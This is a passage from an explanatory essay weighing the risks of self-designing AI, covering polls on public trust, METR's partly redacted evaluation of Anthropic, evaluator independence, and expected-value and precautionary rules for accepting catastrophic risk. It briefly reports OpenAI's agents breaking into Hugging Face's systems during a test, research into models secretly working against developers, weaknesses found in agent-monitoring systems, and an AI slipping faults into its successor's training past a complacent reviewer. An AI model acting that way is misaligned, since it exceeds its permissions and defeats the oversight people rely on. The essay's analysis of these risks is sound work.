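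Contractualism can give her claim great weight. Suppose her prospects are worth 2 on the earlier scale and a healthy man's are worth 9. Going ahead with self-designing AI brings a 2% chance that everyone dies. Otherwise, it raises his prospects to 9.1 and gives her a 30% chance of a cure that would bring hers to 9. Overall, his prospects fall to about 8.9 and hers double to about 4.0. Judged beforehand, her complaint against delay is about 25 times as strong as his against going ahead, and adding billions of healthy people would not change this. Judged by outcomes, however, he would lose 9 in a catastrophe, which is more than the 7 she could lose by missing a cure.

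These numbers are invented, and her claim depends heavily on how much self-design would raise her chance of a cure. If it raised that chance by only 0.3%, going ahead would leave her slightly worse off too. The lower figure may be more accurate for patients who would still have to wait for clinical trials.

The comparison also treats failing to help someone as morally equal to endangering them. In another of Hansson's examples, a factory has a gas leak, and the only person who can repair it would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying, or about ten expected deaths. Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him. The woman with cancer also faces a high risk while everyone else faces a small one, so she could ask for similar protection.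 But her illness already threatens her life, whereas the repairman would be in danger only if he were sent.

People who judge actions only by their results will reject the distinction between failing to save someone and endangering her, because she can die either way. Ordinary morality gives the distinction some weight. A patient's need can justify some extra risk to other people, so an ambulance driver may break the speed limit to save her, but may not take a short cut along a crowded pavement. Failing to benefit someone is serious, but generally not as serious as endangering people who have not agreed to the risk.

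This argument works better for a company's own restraint than for a government ban. A company that decides not to build a system withholds a possible benefit, but a government that bans it stops others from providing that benefit. The ban would need a stronger justification, such as good evidence that the system would harm other people.

Even if a delay is justified, the woman with cancer would still be owed something. Hansson says good reasons may override a person's right without cancelling it, and the same could be true of her claim to help. Governments that slow self-designing AI could fund faster clinical trials and give medical researchers more access to AI tools that people closely direct. That would be easier to justify to her than only asking her to wait.

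## How public trust is measured, earned and lost

A developer can justify a risk to the people who bear it only if those people have reason to believe what the developer says. Most people cannot inspect an AI company's unreleased models, so they rely on what the company, an outside evaluator or a government tells them. Polls from autumn 2026 show that many Americans trust neither AI companies nor political parties on this subject. Whether this distrust is a reason against building self-designing AI depends on whom people distrust, what they distrust them to do, and whether the distrust is justified.

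### Trust in whom, and for what

In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as accepting that others could harm you while expecting that they will not. Parents accept this risk when they leave a child with a babysitter. Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance using the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his punctual habits. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

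Baier also proposed testing whether trust is healthy by asking if it would survive each side knowing what the other was relying on. For example, a patient may trust her doctor's prescriptions while he relies on her not knowing that the drug's manufacturer pays him. Her trust would collapse if she found out. Similarly, one could ask whether people would still believe an AI company's safety claims if they saw what it had left out.

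The philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised the common aim of increasing trust in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC. More trust is no improvement if people place it in a fraudster. They should trust those who are trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and they need evidence they can assess to work out who that is. A person may be trustworthy in one matter and not in another, so a question about trust in "AI" is too vague to be very useful. It could concern at least four parties:

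| Party | What people might trust it to do | Evidence an outsider could use |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Do what its developers and users intend | Independent tests and a record of failures |
| A developer | Report dangers honestly and respect its own limits | Whether its past reports matched what its staff knew |
| An evaluator | Find problems and publish them | Its methods, its funding and the data behind its findings |
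| A government | Make rules and enforce them against powerful companies | Laws, inspections and penalties |

Trust in one party can make up for distrust of another. An airline passenger who knows nothing about the airline may still board because she trusts the aviation regulator. On Baier's account, people can rely on a machine but not trust it, because it has no goodwill towards them. They trust the people who built it and vouch for it instead. Self-design weakens this arrangement, because the more of a system another AI has designed, the less of it the developers can vouch for from their own knowledge.

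### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults for CBS News on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, partly because they hoped for medical breakthroughs and thought the United States needed AI to compete.

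Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% thought it would be a bad thing, and 32% were unsure or did not answer. When asked which mattered more for the United States, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The survey also found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

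In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about four in ten trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

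The wording of the questions affects how much one can conclude from these polls. Reuters and Ipsos made people choose between safety and leadership, and many of the 73% who chose safety may want both. Their answers may therefore be consistent with the CBS poll, in which most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. It is also hard to oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly". A question that named a drawback, such as a year's delay that would let Chinese companies catch up, would probably divide people more.

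Small changes between polls may mean little. The share of people who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

People may also want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to loss of control. CBS News found that those who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. Truck driver Ron Theusch told the Associated Press that he worried first about self-driving trucks taking his job, and also mentioned the robots in *Terminator*.

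None of the questions in these news reports were about AI that designs its successor. The closest were about human control and AI acting on its own. Someone who wants AI to stay under human control might accept weak recursion, which people direct, but reject strong recursion. Pollsters could ask about each separately, and then whether the answer would change if another country went ahead.

The Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, compared with 89% in India and 44% in the United States. A median of 37% trusted the United States to do it. Many of the leading developers are American, so people elsewhere depend on a regulator that most of them do not say they trust. The survey came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

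### METR's conclusions and the missing evidence

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows what the public may have to take on trust even when a company gives outsiders access. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact anything not already public and removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could hardly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hid.

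METR did not see everything either. According to the process notes quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive, and the staff interviews excluded some topics.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster and were commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors. The company's alternative is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Fear of a race between AI companies is a good reason to keep training methods secret. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's business shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell which reason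 applied to which passage.

Six weeks before the report appeared, Ajeya Cotra argued for publishing more evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions on difficult scientific questions, without having to trust an evaluator's judgement.

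Cotra gives several reasons for openness. AI companies struggle to share safety methods privately with competitors, so they mostly learn from what others publish. Outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they may balance safety and speed differently. Publication also makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly to the company. She does not expect complete openness, and notes that METR kept some of its own prompts and code private when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

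METR acknowledges that the Anthropic report falls short of this standard. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project concluded that progress had roughly doubled. Readers therefore have to trust that Anthropic supplied accurate data and did not hide bad news, and that METR interpreted ambiguous evidence well. They can check part of the conclusion against the scores of public models, but not METR's view of what might slow progress.

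Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, shows why access to the evidence matters. The public version described AI's boost to the company's research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

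Anthropic's statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But someone who read only the public version could have imagined a figure of 1.3. O'Neill argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and the two documents illustrate the difference. Unlike a redacted passage, a selective summary gives readers no sign that something is missing. The public learned of the gap only because Anthropic had let METR read the private version.

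### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic has since agreed to better terms for METR's future work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted contents. Evaluators in a lower tier, including SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, need approval to publish.

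OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

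Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even generous access would not be enough, because METR is too small, too close to the AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. By comparison, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

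METR's defenders can point to its funding and its record. According to ETV Bharat, it relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need a company's money to survive. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about the risks of automated research in its February report, although METR agreed with the claim on other evidence. METR's staff also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

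This record counters the charge that METR is unwilling to criticise the companies, but METR still lacks authority over them. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. METR can publish a warning but cannot force anyone to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI also still choose who evaluates them.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to win

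In a 1993 paper, *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic tested how news affects trust. He gave 103 students 45 invented news items about a large nuclear power plant near their homes and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up, had a much larger effect than good news, such as a clean safety record.

Slovic suggested several reasons for this. An accident is a specific event that people can remember, while safe operation is mostly uneventful. The Hugging Face breach, for example, is easy to describe in a headline, but the tests that OpenAI's agents completed without escaping are unlikely to be reported. He also suggested that people tend to find bad news more believable than good news. Once they distrust someone, they may avoid the contact that could change their minds, or interpret what they hear in light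 of that distrust.

The pattern may partly reflect what people already believe. When Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon repeated the study with genetically modified food in Britain in 2004, bad news again had more effect than good news, but people's existing attitudes explained some of the difference.

Losing trust quickly can also be reasonable. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of a serious incident in any month, and a careless one has a 10% chance. A month without an incident is only 1.1 times as likely at the careful company (0.99 ÷ 0.90), so it is weak evidence of care. An incident is ten times as likely at the careless company. It would take about 24 months without an incident to restore the trust justifiably lost after one, because 1.1²⁴ is roughly 10.

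Companies have a reason to hide accidents, since they may lose more trust by admitting one than they gain by being honest. Readers who want candour should distinguish between a company that reports its own failure and one that outsiders catch, but a company deciding whether to disclose an accident cannot count on readers to do this.

Only one item in Slovic's study raised trust substantially. It described an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to close the plant if they thought it unsafe. None of the evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI has comparable power over a training run.

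### What a resignation tells outsiders

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. He reportedly left before his equity had vested. Giving up money makes a warning more credible, because someone who did not believe the warning would have little reason to do so. Coxon's experience inside the company also added to his credibility.

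But outsiders cannot easily tell what he learned there. A person who had read only public research could reach the same conclusion, and an employee who knows something alarming may have to keep it confidential. A resignation is stronger evidence if the person describes specific facts others can check, or if several people with access to the same information independently reach the same view. A large company will also lose some worried employees even if its safety work is good.

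Staying does not show that an employee feels safe, either. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, repeated the warning and put the chance of such a catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. An employee with his view might stay to work on safety, while another might leave to avoid contributing to the danger. The decision depends as much on where employees think they can help as on how large they think the risk is. But if the most worried people keep leaving, the company may become less cautious.

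It would be better if employees could raise concerns without giving up their jobs. According to NDTV, METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. Those interviews would also reach worried employees who have decided to stay.

### Whether distrust is a reason to stop

Polls would only partly support critics who argued that developers should stop building self-designing AI because it would put everyone at risk and most people do not trust those who build it. More than half of Americans want AI development to slow down, but very few want it to stop completely. Many also distrust the politicians who would have to enforce a ban. People who expect companies to break their promises may equally doubt that a government would apply a ban fairly or that other countries would respect it.

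A developer could reply that most people know too little about the subject for their distrust to count. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about companies calling for a slowdown, but probably few of them could explain how a model helps train its successor. Opinions that people form on the spot can also change with the wording of a question.

Deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures what people think after they have learned about an issue and discussed it. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, and let them discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. They then ask the original questions again. When Texas electricity companies used the method in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose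 from 52% to 84%, so the first survey was a poor guide to their considered views.

A deliberative poll on self-designing AI could let participants question both Dean Ball, who defends weak recursion, and Yoshua Bengio, who wants to ban the fully autonomous kind. Whoever pays for the event could slant the briefing, so critics and supporters should both approve it. Participants would still lack the evidence that Anthropic redacted. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and wants Congress to obtain METR's full report. Elected representatives could then examine the evidence without publishing the training methods, though people who distrust both parties might not be reassured.

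People without technical knowledge can also have good reasons for distrust. A driver does not need to understand engines to distrust a garage that has hidden a fault from her. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without OpenAI noticing at first, and Anthropic's public report understated how fast its research was accelerating. Someone who knows only these two facts has reason not to rely on a developer's word alone.

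When people are right to distrust a developer, that is therefore a reason to require proof from someone else. A restaurant with an unreliable owner can stay open if inspectors can check the kitchen. But if nobody can inspect it and the food could kill every customer, the restaurant should stay shut until somebody can. Self-designing AI is now between these two cases. METR can see much of what happens inside Anthropic, but it cannot stop it or show the public most of the evidence. The case for stopping development grows stronger as the systems become more dangerous and outsiders remain unable to check them.

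### Whether high trust would make building safe

Public trust does not measure whether AI is safe. Indians were about twice as likely as Americans to trust their own government to regulate AI, even though many of the same models are available in both countries. Majority support for self-designing AI would not make it safe, although public support may matter for other reasons, including whether people have had a fair say.

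Trust can still help when it is well founded. People who rightly trust a regulator are more likely to use a safe medicine and to act on a warning. Employees who trust their managers may report mistakes sooner. If people distrust everyone equally, a company gains little from being careful, and a good evaluator's warning may have no more influence than an advertisement.

Misplaced trust is more dangerous with self-designing AI than with most products because it can weaken the checks that would reveal that the trust is misplaced. A manager who has approved 200 of an AI system's proposals and found nothing wrong may stop reading them closely. The manager is then less likely to notice if the next proposal introduces a fault into the training of the system's successor.

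## Rules for weighing benefits against catastrophe

Even an evaluator everyone rightly trusted could only report how dangerous a system seems. Someone would still have to decide whether the danger is worth accepting. The most common method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Critics give more weight to the worst outcome, or to keeping the choice open until people know more.

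### Going ahead, waiting or never building

Let B be the benefit if self-designing AI goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and *p* the probability of catastrophe. If never building it counts as zero, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive only if

p < B ÷ (B + L)

If a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as success would be good, B is 1, L is 10 and the highest acceptable risk is 1/11, or about 9%. If it would be a thousand times as bad, the limit is about 0.1%.

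At a risk of 5% and a loss of 10, going ahead is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is better than never building. But it may be better still to wait. Suppose a delay costs a share *d* of the benefit, for example because some patients die before a cure arrives, and lowers the risk from *p* to *q*. Waiting is then worth (1 − q)(1 − d)B − qL. Subtracting the value of going ahead now shows that waiting is better if

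(p − q)(B + L) > d(1 − q)B

The left side is the gain from the lower risk. It includes B as well as L because a catastrophe would also destroy the benefit. The right side is what people lose from the delay, and they lose it only if the project goes well.

If the delay reduces the benefit by 2%, it has to lower the risk by only 0.17 percentage points, from 5% to about 4.83%, to be justified. If L were 0, so that failure merely left people without the benefit, the risk would have to fall by about 1.9 points, or 11 times as much.

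Building after a delay can be better than building now but still worse than never building. If L is 1,000, almost any cut in a 5% risk would justify a short delay. But building after the delay would still be worse than never building unless the risk had fallen below about 0.1%.

The result therefore depends heavily on how large the loss is compared with the benefit. Two well-known models of advanced AI lead to very different conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about this comparison.

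### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the economist behind the innovation model described earlier, weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. In the paper's simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. It also brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs, a figure Jones made up for illustration.

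If another year of AI raises people's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing them, it is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times as much, or roughly $250,000 compared with $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need for extra money.

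How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

With a γ of 1, the ratio reaches ten only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years of AI and involves a one in three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, it reaches ten after consumption has risen by 57%, which takes four and a half years and involves a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at a ratio of five, and since the ratio is already higher than that, they should never start.

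Jones also considers a single risk that people take once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 2 and Jones's other figures, infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1%. An average American's well-being is already 6 on a scale that ends at 7, and ordinary growth would gradually close much of the gap. Infinite wealth would add little to well-being, whereas extinction would destroy all of it. If γ is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists often assume a γ above 1.

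Longer lives justify taking much more risk than greater wealth does. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years do not lose their value the way extra money does. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on medicine, but the evidence for what self-designing AI would add there is still weak.

Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects death rates. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because more is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from about 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so longer lives also make the population grow faster. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, and the population stayed the same size, the case for accepting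 such a high risk would largely disappear.

Jones says his models leave out the possibility of delaying AI until it is safer. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. People who think the chance of everyone dying is worse, as in the earlier vaccine example, would accept less risk.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does account for the harm of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

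Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone were above 97%. This again follows the rule B ÷ (B + L), with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

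To find the best time to launch, Bostrom compares the chance of dying while waiting with the progress of safety research. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which research lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is zero or negative, they should launch immediately. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting would cut the risk by 2 percentage points, but people would have about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. The best wait is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

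These results depend on the assumptions. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, because they give less weight to the centuries they might gain. People who are old, ill or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait.

Bostrom also allows for the possibility that extra years become less valuable as lives get longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. But this lowers the acceptable risk less than one might expect. Even someone who valued 1,400 years only twice as much as 40 would accept a risk of up to 50%.

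In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before a system exists from the time between building and deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises building it quickly and then being ready to pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely.

With self-designing AI, there may be no safe period between building and deployment. A system that does research inside a company could influence its successor long before any customer uses it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Bostrom accepts that there may be no distinct moment of launch, but thinks his reasoning still applies to a gradual process. The trade-off between risk and delay does seem to apply there, but the advice to pause late seems to apply less well.

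In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this and reserves the subject for later work, noting that his 2003 paper showed how even very long delays could be worthwhile if we count everyone who might ever live. Häggström does not think this is enough, because policymakers may treat the calculations as advice. If L includes the loss of all later generations, a tiny cut in risk could justify a delay of many years.

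Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's model reflects what living people want. He thinks most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to the age of 1,000. He adds that Bostrom says nothing about their consent.

A reply to readers under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts that people have wishes the model does not capture. For example, parents may want a later launch for their children's sake, while the children may want an earlier one for their parents. The reply defends studying the interests of existing people as one part of a more complex ethical view. This is reasonable, but it means the model's waiting times are not a complete answer.

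### Keeping the choice open

In a 1974 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley to build a dam. People who wait can still build the dam next year, but they cannot restore the valley once they have flooded it. If they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, they have a reason to wait even when building now looks slightly better on average. The advantage of keeping the choice open until they know more is called option value.

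Delay can have option value even if it doesn't make the system safer. In the earlier case, the risk is 5%, B is 1, L is 10 and going ahead now is worth 0.45. Suppose a delay reduces the benefit by 2% and leaves the system just as dangerous, but gives researchers time to develop a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. If the developer abandons every system that fails, the chance of launching a dangerous one is 1% and the chance of launching a safe one is 85.5%. Waiting is then worth 0.855 × 0.98 − 0.01 × 10, or about 0.74.

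Waiting brings this gain only if the developer is willing to act on the result. If the developer would launch the system whatever the test found, waiting would be worth only 0.43, slightly less than going ahead now. Bostrom makes a similar point about his own model of safety tests, in which the best plan is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they do not. That plan helps only if decision-makers follow it.

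The same reasoning can support adopting a technology slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that many industries could use and whose dangers society discovers over time. In their model, adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more could go wrong before people understand the risks.

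Companies may still adopt AI too quickly, because they do not bear all the harm they cause. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively suggest combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular industries. The economist Joshua Gans finds that, in many cases, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. Payment afterwards may work better for a faulty medical program, but not for a global catastrophe.

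We learn most from gradual adoption when a small trial can reveal a problem before it spreads. If one hospital tries an AI system for scheduling operations and finds that it misses urgent cases, other hospitals can avoid it. Self-designing AI is harder to confine to a small trial, because a single company could build a system that affects everyone. Developers could come closer by letting AI take over one part of AI research, such as speeding up training code, and checking the results before handing over the next part. This would show how well people can supervise weak recursion, but might reveal little about strong recursion.

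### When waiting teaches nothing

A pause can also increase the total risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of developing more capable AI from the danger of the AI that already exists. A pause suspends only the first. If development later resumes on exactly the same path and nobody has learned anything, people face the same development risk as before, plus the risk from existing AI during the pause.

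Suppose existing systems carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each month. A six-month pause that achieved nothing would add about 0.6 percentage points to the total risk. If safety research made existing systems about 10% safer each month, the added risk would fall to about 0.45 points. Lessons from the pause could also make every later stage of development safer, so the pause could easily be worthwhile.

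However, a lack of progress does not always favour launching. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if research never lowers the risk, people should launch immediately when the risk is 95% but never when it is 99%. If they value each year 3% less than the year before, they should refuse even at 50%.

Researchers might learn nothing about self-designing AI by waiting if the most important dangers appear only in systems more capable than today's. They could spend years studying models that behave well for reasons that will not apply to later ones. A pause could also fail if companies moved their safety staff to other work or kept improving chips and algorithms. Bostrom warns that if those improvements built up during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. He adds that a temporary pause could become permanent, and that pausing too early could make people less willing to pause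 later.

These are reasons to choose the timing and purpose of a pause carefully. Someone who proposes a pause should be able to name a question that researchers could answer in the time available, and the answer that would change the decision. Waiting for people to "understand AI better" gives no indication of when to end the pause. The test with deliberately hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues suggest is a good example of a question specific enough to justify one.

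People may also learn very little by going ahead. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, spread evenly across the months. A month without a catastrophe barely changes the estimate, and people may learn that the system is dangerous only when it is too late.

### Precaution and the worst case

All these calculations need a probability, and there are no past cases of self-designing AI from which to estimate one. The precautionary principle is meant for such situations. Governments adopted a version of it at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, under which they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The principle rules out waiting for proof of danger but does not specify how much caution is enough.

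The more exact maximin rule requires people to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If going ahead could bring a loss of 10 and never building brings neither gain nor loss, then under this rule they should never build. The answer is the same however large the benefit, and even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that someone who followed this rule would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

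In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle, based on conditions that John Rawls had set out for using maximin. People should follow it only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees;
- the other options could have outcomes they cannot accept;
- those outcomes are realistic threats and not just imaginable ones.

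Harsanyi's traveller does not meet these conditions, because airlines have good accident statistics and he cares a great deal about the job. Self-designing AI comes closer to meeting them. Nobody has reliable odds, and most people would find extinction or a permanent loss of control unacceptable. Many researchers also consider these outcomes realistic, although others do not.

The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the possible gains. Jones's results help explain why people disagree about whether it is met. If the gain is extra wealth and γ is 2 or more, people who are already comfortable have little reason to gamble for it. But the woman with cancer described earlier cares a great deal about a possible cure, and never building self-designing AI guarantees her very little. Gardiner's principle is therefore easier to apply to a project meant to make goods cheaper than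 to one with a good chance of saving lives.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because caution also creates risks. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and more people may die from the pollution. Delaying AI could likewise lead to deaths if it held back new medicines or left people less able to prevent a pandemic. A principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both building AI and waiting.

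One can answer, as with future generations, that humanity could recover from a delay but not from extinction. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes that considers the burdens of precautions and the new risks they create. Under that principle, delay is the more cautious choice if its worst realistic outcome is limited and reversible.

This answer is weaker if delay could also end in extinction. Someone might argue that only superintelligence could stop an engineered virus that would otherwise kill everyone. The worst outcomes of building it and of delaying would then be equally bad, so maximin would not favor either option. People would have to consider how likely each threat was and whether they could prevent it in other ways, such as better vaccines and closer control of laboratories. The answer also offers little to the woman with cancer, who may die whichever option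 society chooses.

Another objection is that a large enough threat could justify almost anything, even if it is extremely unlikely. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but threatens an astronomically large harm unless his victim hands over a wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the problem does not apply to AI, because the proposed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. It also compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

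### When the estimate itself is wrong

Suppose a company produces a safety case, a structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, and concludes that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. This figure is correct only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is not. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

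P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times the company's estimate.

Serious flaws in published research are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they examined them all as closely as the top journals do. A flaw can lie in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, or in the calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release as much energy as 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released as much as 15 million tonnes because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.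 The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

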